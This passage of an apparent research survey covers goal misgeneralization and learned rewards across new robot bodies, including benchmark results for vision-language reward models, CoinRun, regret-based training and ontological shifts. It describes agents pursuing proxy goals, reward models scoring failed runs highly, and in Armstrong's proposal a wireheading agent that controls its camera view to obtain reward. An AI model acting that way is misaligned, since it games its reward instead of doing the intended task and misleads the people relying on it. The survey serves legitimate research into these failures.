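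The most useful failures may be those of the agent optimising the reward. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 synthetic labels on runs in which the planner was already exploiting an earlier version of the reward. Under hard search, the average true score rose from 504 to 834. When they also penalised plans on which five separately trained rewards disagreed, it reached 975, above the copied policy's 898. Mattson and colleagues similarly suggest that asking for new labels during training could correct X-RLHF's insensitivity to the third block. For a new body, those labels would have to come from its own attempts, so it would no longer be held out, and its success would be weaker evidence that the original videos were enough to identify the goal.

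## General-purpose robot judges on a new robot

If every new body needs fresh labels from its own attempts, little of the work on the old bodies carries over. Robotics researchers have tried to avoid this by training one reward model on many robots and tasks, whereas XIRL's encoder worked for a single task. The newer models take a video and a written instruction, such as "Hang all three mugs on the mug rack", and score how much of the task the robot has completed. Since the instruction states the goal, experimenters can change it while keeping the same video and see whether the score changes.

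### One model for every task

Most of these reward models start from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and images. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts one using more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The resulting model, RoboMeter-4B, estimates after each frame how much of the task is complete.

The labels for successful recordings again use elapsed time as progress, but Liang and colleagues added three kinds of example that make time a worse guide:

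- Some recordings run forwards and then rewind, with labels that fall during the rewind.
- Others come with the instruction for a different task, and their labels are zero throughout.
- In a third kind, the model receives two videos and has to pick the one that better fits the instruction. Failed runs can serve here without anyone having to label their progress frame by frame.

The researchers also reduced every video to eight frames so that length could not indicate which video was better. Like AIRL's designers, they removed proxies they had thought of in advance.

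Other methods need less training or use more input. GVL prompts a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 to estimate progress from the frames. TOPReward uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the word "True" as a sign that the task is complete. Robo-Dopamine estimates the progress between two moments of a run and also receives pictures of the start and end of a successful demonstration.

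### High scores for poor work

Tian and colleagues compared GVL, ReWiND and an early version of Robo-Dopamine with people's rankings of real robot runs from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites choose tasks for robots and score the results. On pick-and-place tasks, the models put 72% to 77% of pairs of runs in the same order as the evaluators. On tool-use tasks, the figure was only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one recording, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, but the scores from two of the models kept rising. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress that merely accompanied success in training.

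They then gave GVL examples of failure before asking it to score a run. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding pictures from real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on the simplest tasks. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed run.

One objection is that the models lack information about force, touch and sound, so they can't be expected to notice rough handling. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these runs accurately without such information.

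### Changing the robot, the surroundings or the instruction

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these reward models on 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. The 2,792 test recordings fall into three groups: a standard robot in standard surroundings, a different robot doing the same tasks with the same criteria for success, and the standard robot with different lighting, surfaces and clutter on the table. People marked the stages and errors in the recordings, so the researchers knew the right answers.

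To compute the outcome score, Liu and colleagues average a model's scores over the last 2% of each run. They then pair each successful run with every unsuccessful run at the same task and count how often the successful run has the higher average, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

To test whether the model uses the instruction, they take a successful video and write four altered instructions for it. Each changes the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. For the mug task, the altered instructions are to hang plates, to stand the mugs on the table, to put them beside the rack, and to hang exactly two and leave one on the table. If Δ(l) is the progress that the model reports between the start and end of the video under instruction l, the model gets credit for that video only if

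Δ(true instruction) > the largest Δ(altered instruction)

A tie counts as a failure. Random scores would pass about one time in five. An easier version of the test uses instructions for other tasks instead of altered instructions.

Three more measures concern progress during a successful run:

- The forward score is the rank correlation between the model's scores and time. It is 100 if the scores rise throughout the video.
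- The reversal score comes from playing the video forwards and then backwards. It averages two rank correlations, one with rising progress in the first half and one with falling progress in the second.
- The memory score is the forward score on tasks where the robot keeps returning to similar-looking states, such as pressing a button five times.

A model whose score simply rose with elapsed time would get 100 for the forward and memory scores and 0 for the reversal score.

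### Scores before and after the change of robot

The table gives each score on the standard robot, followed by the score on the new one. Each score is an average of the simulated and real-world results. Flora is a reward model released by Nvidia, and the last row is for a program that returned random numbers.

| Model | Outcomes | Altered instructions | Other tasks' instructions | Reversal | Memory |
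|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 → 90.25 | 46.72 → 38.41 | 70.44 → 74.12 | 96.23 → 96.45 | 89.82 → 78.01 |
| Flora | 89.95 → 91.51 | 69.52 → 68.43 | 81.61 → 82.31 | 83.36 → 85.45 | 90.52 → 81.88 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 81.29 → 85.42 | 29.29 → 28.63 | 82.00 → 79.53 | 89.43 → 90.04 | 2.36 → −7.57 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B | 87.16 → 85.03 | 0.77 → 4.76 | 3.33 → 1.51 | 94.43 → 92.68 | 13.73 → 2.05 |
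| Random numbers | 52.34 → 41.87 | 21.45 → 24.26 | 9.85 → 8.60 | −0.38 → −0.31 | 1.54 → 1.25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and RoboMeter-4B told success from failure about as well on the new robot as on the standard one. They did much worse on both robots when the instructions were altered.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which credits a model for a video only if it ranks the true instruction above all four altered versions. On the standard robot, RoboMeter-4B ranked the true instruction above the one with an altered action 85% of the time, an altered constraint 72% of the time, and an altered placement 71% of the time. For altered objects the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The model ranked the true instruction above all four for only 29% of the videos.

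The gap remains after a correction for guessing. Liu and colleagues' leaderboard rescales the scores so that guessing gets about 0 and a perfect model gets 100. GPT-6.1 Sol's rescaled scores on the new robot are about 80 for outcomes and 23 for altered instructions, and RoboMeter-4B's are 71 and 11.

Some of the altered instructions are also imperfect tests. Several name objects that are not in the scene, and a model that treated "plates" as a wording mistake would lose the point. In one real-world task, the true instruction lets the robot set out a plate, bowl, fork and knife in any order, while an altered version requires the order listed here, which is also the order in the benchmark's description of the procedure. A run that follows this order satisfies both instructions, so a perfect model should report a tie and would get no credit. But this flaw affects only one task and could lower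 a model's overall score by at most 3.6 points.

Flora's results show that a model can do well on both tests. Its score for altered instructions was the highest of any model and barely changed when the robot did. Liu and colleagues connect this to its training, which included partly completed tasks and explicit criteria for each step. They cannot isolate the cause, because the models also differ in size, training data and input.

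### Proxies that the new robot left in place

The reversal score addresses the earlier worry that a reward could pass a test on a new body by following time instead of progress. On the standard robot, TOPReward's larger version had a forward score of 93.59 but a reversal score of only 25.32, because its scores tended to keep rising while the video ran backwards. Its forward score on the new robot was 93.82, so a test that changed the robot and measured only the forward score would have missed this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol and RoboMeter-4B had high reversal scores, so elapsed time cannot be the main basis of their scores.

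RoboMeter-4B failed the memory test on both robots. It receives eight frames spread over the run so far, but its scores did not reliably rise as the robot completed more steps. A reward like this could not teach any robot to press a button five times.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the excessive scores that Tian and colleagues had described, though they report this test only for the standard robot. In some runs, the robot makes a mistake and tries but fails to correct it. The score should fall once the correction has visibly failed, but GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell in 48% of these cases and RoboMeter-4B's in 45%, apparently because the attempt earned credit whether or not it worked.

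### Were the tests comparable, and was the robot new?

The outcome scores for the two robots come from different mixtures of runs. Liu and colleagues describe the full collection for two tasks, one of which is to put four pens in a holder. For the standard robot, that task has 100 recordings:

- 15 ordinary successes;
- 40 successes with the pens in other orders and the arms in swapped roles;
- 15 runs with a mistake that the robot ignores;
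- 15 runs with a mistake that it corrects;
- 15 runs with a mistake that it tries and fails to correct.

The new robot has only 20 recordings, 10 of ordinary successes and 10 of ignored mistakes. The standard robot's recordings include corrected runs and runs with failed corrections, which can look much alike, so its pairs are probably harder to put in order. RoboMeter-4B's higher score on the new robot (85.42, compared with 81.29 on the standard one) therefore does not show that it was better at judging the new robot.

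The samples are also small. The random numbers should score 50 on both robots, but they scored 52.34 on one and 41.87 on the other. A change of a few points therefore means little, although a collapse would still have been visible.

The scores for altered instructions are easier to compare because they use only ordinary successes for both robots. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 46.72 to 38.41. The drop may be real, but the videos were different, and the two tasks with full descriptions had 10 videos each instead of 15.

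The recordings with changed surroundings are a better comparison for the outcome scores, because in both of those tasks they contain the same mixture of runs as the recordings of the new robot. RoboMeter-4B scored 79.14 with the standard robot in new surroundings and 85.42 with the new robot in standard surroundings. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B scored 80.33 and 85.03. A different table and different lighting seem to have lowered these models' scores more than a different robot did.

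It is also unclear how new the robots were to the judges. In simulation, the standard robot is made by ARX and the new one is a pair of UR5e arms. In the real world, the standard robot is AgiBot's Genie02 and the new one is an ARX, so the ARX is standard in one half of the benchmark and "new" in the other. RoboMeter-4B's training data included Open-X, a collection from many robots that may have contained either of the new arms. The training data also included part of AgiBot World, a dataset from the maker of the Genie02, so the standard robot may have been the more familiar one in the real-world tests. GPT-6.1 Sol's training data could have included videos of all these robots.

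Even if both new robots were missing from the training data, these two models would not have faced the same test as XIRL. They never learned the benchmark's tasks from the standard robot, so their results compare performance on two test robots and don't measure transfer from one to the other. The benchmark's one-shot track is closer to XIRL's test, because each model receives one demonstration of the task by the standard robot and then scores runs by the other robot.

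### When the demonstration outweighs the instruction

Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B belongs to this track. Let d(x, y) be its estimate of how much progress the robot makes between moments x and y, from −1 to 1. Its score for the present moment is

v = [d(start, now) + (1 + d(goal, now)) + r] / 3

where "goal" is the last picture of the demonstration and r is a running total of small steps since the start of the run. Halfway through a task, d(start, now) should be 0.5, d(goal, now) should be −0.5 and r should be 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5. As in XIRL, a picture of the finished task helps to define the goal, but here the model also receives an instruction.

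When the demonstration showed the standard robot, the model's outcome score was 87.16 on that robot and 85.03 on the new one. The new robot's mix of runs was probably easier, so the true drop may be larger than two points. The model still clearly distinguished success from failure on a body not shown in the demonstration.

Its score for altered instructions on the standard robot was 0.77, far below the 21.45 scored by random numbers, mostly because it produced so many ties. For each of the four kinds of alteration, it reported exactly the same progress under the true and altered instructions in more than half the comparisons. When the two estimates differed, it preferred the true instruction between 47% and 66% of the time. Even an instruction for an unrelated task usually made too little difference to its estimate. The larger 8B version also scored low, with 1.23 for altered instructions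 and 0.73 for other tasks' instructions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model follows the demonstrated goal more than the stated one, which would explain both results. The test changed only the instruction and kept the same video and demonstration pictures. A model that compared the video with the demonstration would therefore judge the task complete whether the instruction mentioned three mugs, two mugs or plates.

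The explanation is plausible but untested, since Liu and colleagues did not run the model without a demonstration. Results from other models suggest that a demonstration does not have to make a model neglect the instruction. ProcVLM-2B uses the demonstration to adjust its weights and does not receive it again during the test. Its score for altered instructions rose from 14.36 without a demonstration to 51.39 with one. VLAC-8B, which does receive pictures from the demonstration during the test, rose from 13.64 to 18.37. Robo-Dopamine's weakness may therefore come from how it learned to use the pictures rather than from having them. Liu and colleagues also tested preview versions of the model. The full method in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) also uses the history of the run, so the scores may not apply to it.

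A model can therefore tolerate a new robot body without identifying the stated goal. In the outcome test, the instruction and the demonstration describe the same task, so a model can succeed by using either one. This is still true with a new robot, because the demonstration remains a good guide to what that robot should achieve. Altering the instruction creates a proxy-distinguishing situation, and Robo-Dopamine's scores hardly responded to that change.

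The model may still have learned a goal, since its outcome scores suggest that it can tell whether a new robot has reached the demonstrated result. Also, someone who demonstrates hanging three mugs but writes "hang exactly two" has given contradictory orders. Developers have to decide whether the demonstration or the written instruction takes priority, and the benchmark gives priority to the written instruction.

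A further experiment could change the robot, the instruction and the robot's behaviour together. The standard robot would demonstrate hanging all three mugs, but the instruction would ask for exactly two, and the new robot would hang two and leave the third on the table. A model that relied on the demonstration would score the task as unfinished, while one that used the instruction would score it as a success. In the existing test, the video always shows what the demonstration showed, so a model never has to give a high score to a run that follows the instruction but differs from the demonstration.

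## The coin at the end of the level

Changing an instruction while keeping the video the same can separate two goals that usually coincide. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two such goals by moving a coin in a video game. This experiment became the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization. The game's reward was correct throughout, so a faulty reward could not explain why the agent pursued the wrong goal.

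### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore led to the same behaviour in every level.

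The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Training on 100,000 layouts had prepared it for unfamiliar terrain, but it had never been rewarded for choosing the coin over the right-hand end.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in 2% of the levels made the agents much less likely to run past it in the test, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. An agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often it would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than this estimate, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

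Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied the coin's position over a limited range. Agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

"Go to the end wall" would also explain the original agent's behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept running right all 114 times it reached it, so "go right" describes its behaviour better.

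The training algorithm had two parts: an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how many points lay ahead. The actor learned from the critic's estimates. Although the points were for the coin, these estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The actor learned to run right instead, so a policy can learn a different proxy from the one in the estimates that guide its training.

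### Loss of skill and wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the moved-coin test from another CoinRun test, in which they changed the contrast of the agent's images. They class the result of the second test as a capability failure, like the failure of the agent that got stuck with an upside-down view.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of a run τ. One is that an agent was pursuing some goal R. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed rule d, without aiming at anything:

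p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the run. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns low reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agent is higher than p_device.

Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths through a grid of 400 squares. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that went straight to where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after the starting point moved, as if the agent had memorised a single route. The method is hard to use outside such small worlds because someone has to list the possible goals and the calculation soon becomes too large.

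Shah and colleagues use a definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. They say that a system is capable of a task if a little extra training or a change of prompt would make it do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then has three conditions in the new setting:

- The system is capable of the intended goal.
- Its actual behaviour does not achieve that goal.
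- Its behaviour does achieve some other goal.

The first condition excludes an agent that runs to the end of the level because it cannot jump high enough to reach the coin. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that hits a shielded agent disappears. The researchers trained the agent in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it in games of 200 steps. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps did not have this problem. The agent's own success created the unfamiliar situation, without anyone moving an object or changing the rules.

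### A wrong policy or a wrong reward

In CoinRun, researchers test a finished policy in new levels. In the block-pushing experiment with XIRL, they train a new policy on a learned reward that may be wrong. The table compares the two designs.

| | CoinRun | Block-pushing with a held-out body |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied for learning | correct reward | videos of successful runs |
| Main suspect if the goal is wrong | policy | learned reward |
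| What changed | the coin's position | the body |
| What stayed fixed | the body and its controls | the zone's position and the task |
| Training after the change | none | a new policy, trained on the learned reward |
| A proxy the change can expose | "go right" | "stay near the zone" |

CoinRun cannot show whether a program would infer the right reward from demonstrations, because the researchers supply the reward. In the held-out-body test, the new body practises and takes its test in the same arena, so the experiment would not expose a policy that had learned the wrong goal from a good reward. For example, a stick might learn to push every block up the screen, which always works when the zone is at the top.

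Moving the zone after the stick has finished training would test for both errors. If the stick pushed the blocks to the zone's old position, the researchers could check how the learned reward scored the result. A high score would mean that the reward was wrong, while a low score would suggest that the reward was right and the policy had learned the wrong goal from it.

Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which the error is in the learned reward. A flight-booking assistant infers a customer's preferences from past choices. The customer, Alice, dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. Her true reward subtracts 1 per unit of cost, 5 per stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant instead learns a reward that adds 1 per unit of cost, subtracts 5 per stop and adds 2 for flying at night. Both rewards explain this choice:

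| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First alternative | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Second alternative | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Alice chose the only non-stop flight, which happened to leave at night and cost more than one of the alternatives. Her next choice is between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. The true rewards are −3 for the day flight and −12 for the night flight, but the learned rewards are 3 and 11, so the assistant books the expensive night flight. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because they treat the assistant as one system that both learns the reward and acts on it.

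More training can correct an error in the agent's policy, but not one in the reward it is trained on. If a CoinRun agent continues training in levels where the coin is not at the end, it scores nothing when it runs past the coin, so the reward pushes it towards the right goal. If an agent's learned reward is wrong, more training makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

An agent may retain traces of an earlier goal even after training on a correct reward. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one object and then trained them to reach another. The agents still favoured features of the first object afterwards, including features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agents' final preferences.

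### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

The CoinRun results suggest that a few levels with the coin elsewhere can correct the agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such levels an agent needs. In one of its tasks, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese.

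A level is distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese outside the corner are distinguishing, because the mouse could go to the corner and stay there. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift occurs when the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was zero.

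Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Suppose the most a mouse can earn in any maze is 1, and 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other 99%, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this mouse. Now suppose 95% of mazes in deployment are distinguishing, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of them. Its average loss is then more than 0.76.

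The first theorem generalises this example. Suppose training may stop when a policy's average is up to ε below the best, and a proxy-seeking policy can lose more than C on every distinguishing level. If α ≤ ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC there. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

An alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of a policy π in a level ℓ is the difference between the best possible result and the policy's own:

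G(π, ℓ) = max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)

V is the expected total reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels in which the current policy has the most regret. If the mouse runs past nearby cheese on its way to the corner, its regret is close to 1. The adversary therefore keeps selecting such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret has regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that can see the whole level can act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so regret in deployment cannot be higher.

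Minimising regret is different from maximising the lowest reward. In a maze where walls block off the cheese, every policy earns nothing, so the reward is as low as possible but the regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested adversaries that chose mazes with low rewards. In most versions of the cheese-in-the-corner task, about 80% of the mazes these adversaries chose were unsolvable. The mice did not learn to perform well in any maze.

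The guarantee depends on an ideal adversary that can find the worst levels, and it covers only the levels available to that adversary. It also assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, which is a problem for reward learning because a learned reward is least reliable in situations the demonstrations did not cover. Under the "lamp brightness" reward, for example, a tall robot that delivered the blocks would have high regret, because using the switch is quicker. Minimising that regret would train the robot to use the switch.

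### Results with keys, chests and cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ keeps and reuses the high-regret levels it finds, and ACCEL also edits those levels to make similar ones. The table shows roughly what share of levels had to be distinguishing before standard training produced the intended goal.

| Task | Proxy | Share needed |
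|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | 10% |

These thresholds depend on how easily the agent can learn the proxy, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the dish task, the researchers deliberately included the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once. When they included each position once, even standard training was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels.

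In the corner task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated from the best possible score for each maze, performed best. It remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. In the dish task, standard training was less effective after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

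Exact regret is rarely available, and ACCEL did worse than standard training on keys and chests when it had to estimate regret. In this task, the agent scores only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Chests outnumber keys in most training levels, but keys outnumber chests in the test. In Langosco and colleagues' original version, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It occasionally even tried to collect the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

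ACCEL estimated regret by comparing the agent's current score in a level with its best previous score there. High scores are hard to get by chance when chests are scarce, so the agent often had no good earlier score for comparison. This made the estimated regret small in the levels that could have corrected the agent.

Some mice trained with regret-based methods also still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. If distinguishing levels never occurred in training, the main versions of these methods could not select them. One version of ACCEL did solve this problem, but only because its designers had let it move the cheese freely. Similarly, an adversary choosing among bodies could not separate the goal from a cue that all those bodies share.

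### Are these just ordinary failures?

A sceptic might find these results unsurprising. The CoinRun agent had only seen coins at the end of the level, so of course it failed when the coin moved. Shah and colleagues mention an image classifier that made a similar mistake. It learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture, but few people would say that it wanted to find snow.

The sceptic is partly right. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a type of generalization failure, and Shah and colleagues accept that the wolf classifier can count as an example. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that the examples to date conclusively show goal misgeneralization only in behaviour. The split between CoinRun's actor and critic also makes it doubtful that the whole system had a single goal.

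However, these agents kept their competence, which an ordinary breakdown would have destroyed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this directly and found that their failing agents did well in ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy in distinguishing levels. For example, the mice were reaching the corner rather than just getting lost.

Brown and Young provide broader evidence that behaviour outside training can be coherent. They offered 108 maze agents 276 pairs of objects and used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, much like chess ratings. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent.

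Competence also affects how much harm a failure can do. When Shah and colleagues' agent followed a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it did far worse than a random policy would have. An agent that stopped moving would have avoided most of the penalties.

However, the line between the two kinds of failure is not always clear. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* notes that in real settings a wrong goal may make a system less capable, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that has visibly lost its skills. The examples are also weak evidence of how common the problem is, since Shah and colleagues designed many of theirs to produce it.

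### When a new body fails

The CoinRun agent had learned to play before the coin moved, so the researchers could see that it kept its skills. A policy for a new body starts with no skills, so if it delivers no blocks, it may have failed to learn, or it may have learned what a wrong reward favoured.

To tell the difference, experimenters could first give the same body the same amount of training on the true reward. If it still failed, the likely cause would be the body or the training algorithm. Shah and colleagues' definition suggests a more direct test, which is to train the failed policy briefly on the true reward. If it succeeded much sooner than a policy trained from scratch, it already had most of the skills it needed.

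They could then check whether the failed policy scored higher on the learned reward than a successful one, as happened with the feeding robot. A high score on the learned reward is better evidence of a newly trained policy's competence than how skilful it looks, because clumsy-looking movements may score highest.

Improving the agent's skills would provide further evidence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of the reward. A better world model should reduce capability failures, but it could worsen goal misgeneralization if the reward model is biased, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Experimenters could therefore give the agent in the new body a more accurate simulator or more practice. If it then scored higher on its learned reward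 and delivered more blocks, it had probably lacked skill, but if it scored higher and delivered fewer, the learned reward was probably wrong.

By these standards, the medium stick that often left the third block behind may have failed because it had the wrong goal. It could push blocks competently, and a stick of the same length had learned to deliver all three when trained on a better reward. But this policy might still have lacked the skill to go back for another block. Experimenters could start it below the last block with the other two already in the zone, so it wouldn't need to go back. If it pushed the block in, it had probably failed earlier because it lacked that skill. If it left the block there, it had probably learned to stop at two.

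## When the agent's concepts change

An agent in these experiments may pursue the wrong object, but moving a coin or pushing a block with a gripper doesn't change what the object is. In an ontological shift, by contrast, the concepts that define the goal change. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a given temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs some way to carry the goal over, and de Blanc proposes a method for this.

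### Translating a goal from one model to another

The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left", the world enters a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol, such as "left end". For each motor symbol x, the old model has a table T₀ˣ, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A₀, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The new model has the same kinds of tables, T₁ˣ and A₁, but may have a different number of states.

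The goal is a utility function U₀, which gives each old state a number. To use it in the new model, the agent needs a map φ, which gives the probability that a new state s₁ corresponds to each old state s₀. The utility of a new state is then an average over the old states that match it:

U₁(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀|s₁) U₀(s₀)

The map has to come from the structure of the two models, because the names of the states are arbitrary. de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that best allows each model to simulate the other:

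T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ

A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

Under the first condition, if we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of action x there, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. Under the second, both models should predict the same sensor readings. The same conditions apply in the opposite direction. A computer program starts from random maps between the models and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

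In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. For comparison, the last column adds another goal, in which each old square is worth its number of steps from the left end.

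| New square | Matching old squares | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "steps from the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal translates as most people would expect because the sensors identify both ends exactly, although the map between the old and new models is rough. From the middle square, predicting through the old model suggests that one step to the right will reach the right end about half the time, when it really takes two steps. A goal of standing one step from the left end would translate less well, since the middle square would get a utility of about ½ despite being two steps from that end.

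In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square. The two goals therefore have the same utility function, and any method that translates only this function must give the same result for both. De Blanc's method sends the agent to the fifth square, which is wrong if the designers wanted it three steps from the left end. De Blanc grants that the fourth square is a somewhat plausible answer, because the corridor is longer than expected. The longer corridor is a proxy-distinguishing situation, and the formula selects a square without any information about what the designers wanted.

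### Why the method needs the same body

The program can compare T₀ˣ with T₁ˣ only because the command x exists in both models. The method therefore depends on de Blanc's assumption that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and a new body can violate that assumption. In the block-pushing benchmark, the gripper has a command to move its arms and the sticks do not, so a stick's model has no table to compare with the gripper's for that command.

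A change of body can make the comparison fail even when the symbols stay the same. Suppose the corridor keeps its four squares, but a repair accidentally swaps the left and right commands. Matching each square with itself makes the sensor readings agree but not the movements, while matching each square with its mirror image makes the movements agree but not the readings. The formula adds up both kinds of mismatch, so it doesn't show that the wiring changed and the corridor did not.

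Designers could avoid translation by defining the goal on the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world. A sensor reading is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it.

### An agent that learns to walk

In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) proposed an experiment that begins with a goal of this kind. An agent in a three-dimensional game world has a laser that can pick up and move nearby objects. At first it can't walk or turn its head. Black cubes drop in front of it at irregular intervals, and it earns a reward for moving them to the bottom right of its field of view. Another agent collects them there, as both are part of a chain of agents passing cubes across the map. The researchers then let the agent walk around. It keeps learning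 about the world but receives no further information about its reward.

Let x be the position of a cube in the world and c the position and direction of the agent's camera. The cube appears in the agent's view at

p = f(x, c)

During training, c has a single value, c₀, so moving a cube to the correct place in the view is the same as moving it to the correct place in the world. Once the agent can walk, c varies and the two can differ. For example, if the agent turns its head up and to the left, a stationary cube moves down and to the right in its view.

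The table lists four ways to extend the goal. The first two are Armstrong's, and the other two follow from the set-up. The last column assumes the researchers also move the next agent in the chain, which would separate the goals further.

| Extended goal | What the walking agent does | If the next agent has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old situation | returns to its old position, looks straight ahead and uses the laser as before | cubes pile up at the old collection point |
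| Control the view | turns its head to make cubes slide down and right | cubes stay where they fell |
| Fill the old place | moves cubes to the old collection point from wherever it stands | cubes pile up at the old collection point |
| Supply the next agent | takes cubes to wherever the next agent is | cubes continue along the chain |

Controlling the view is a form of wireheading, in which an agent obtains its reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It is also the most literal reading of the reward, which referred only to the view. Restoring the old situation is safe but wastes the agent's new abilities.

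Gaining the ability to walk is the closest link between a change of body and an ontological shift, because it forces the agent to replace "bottom right" with concepts that distinguish its own position from the positions of things. In the block-pushing experiments, the camera watched from outside the arena, so no robot could improve its score by moving the camera. A robotics laboratory could come closer to the proposal by learning a reward from videos and then mounting the camera on the held-out robot. If the robot turned the camera towards a photograph of three delivered blocks, the learned reward would be at fault.

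Nobody appears to have run Armstrong's experiment and published the results. His post is a research plan that mainly aims to find out whether an agent can generate the candidate goals itself, including the wireheaded ones, and then choose among them, perhaps by asking its programmers. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared the idea to inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer wrote down as evidence about the one the designer wanted. Shah wrote that at least one project had tried to scale up that method and had found it hard to get working.

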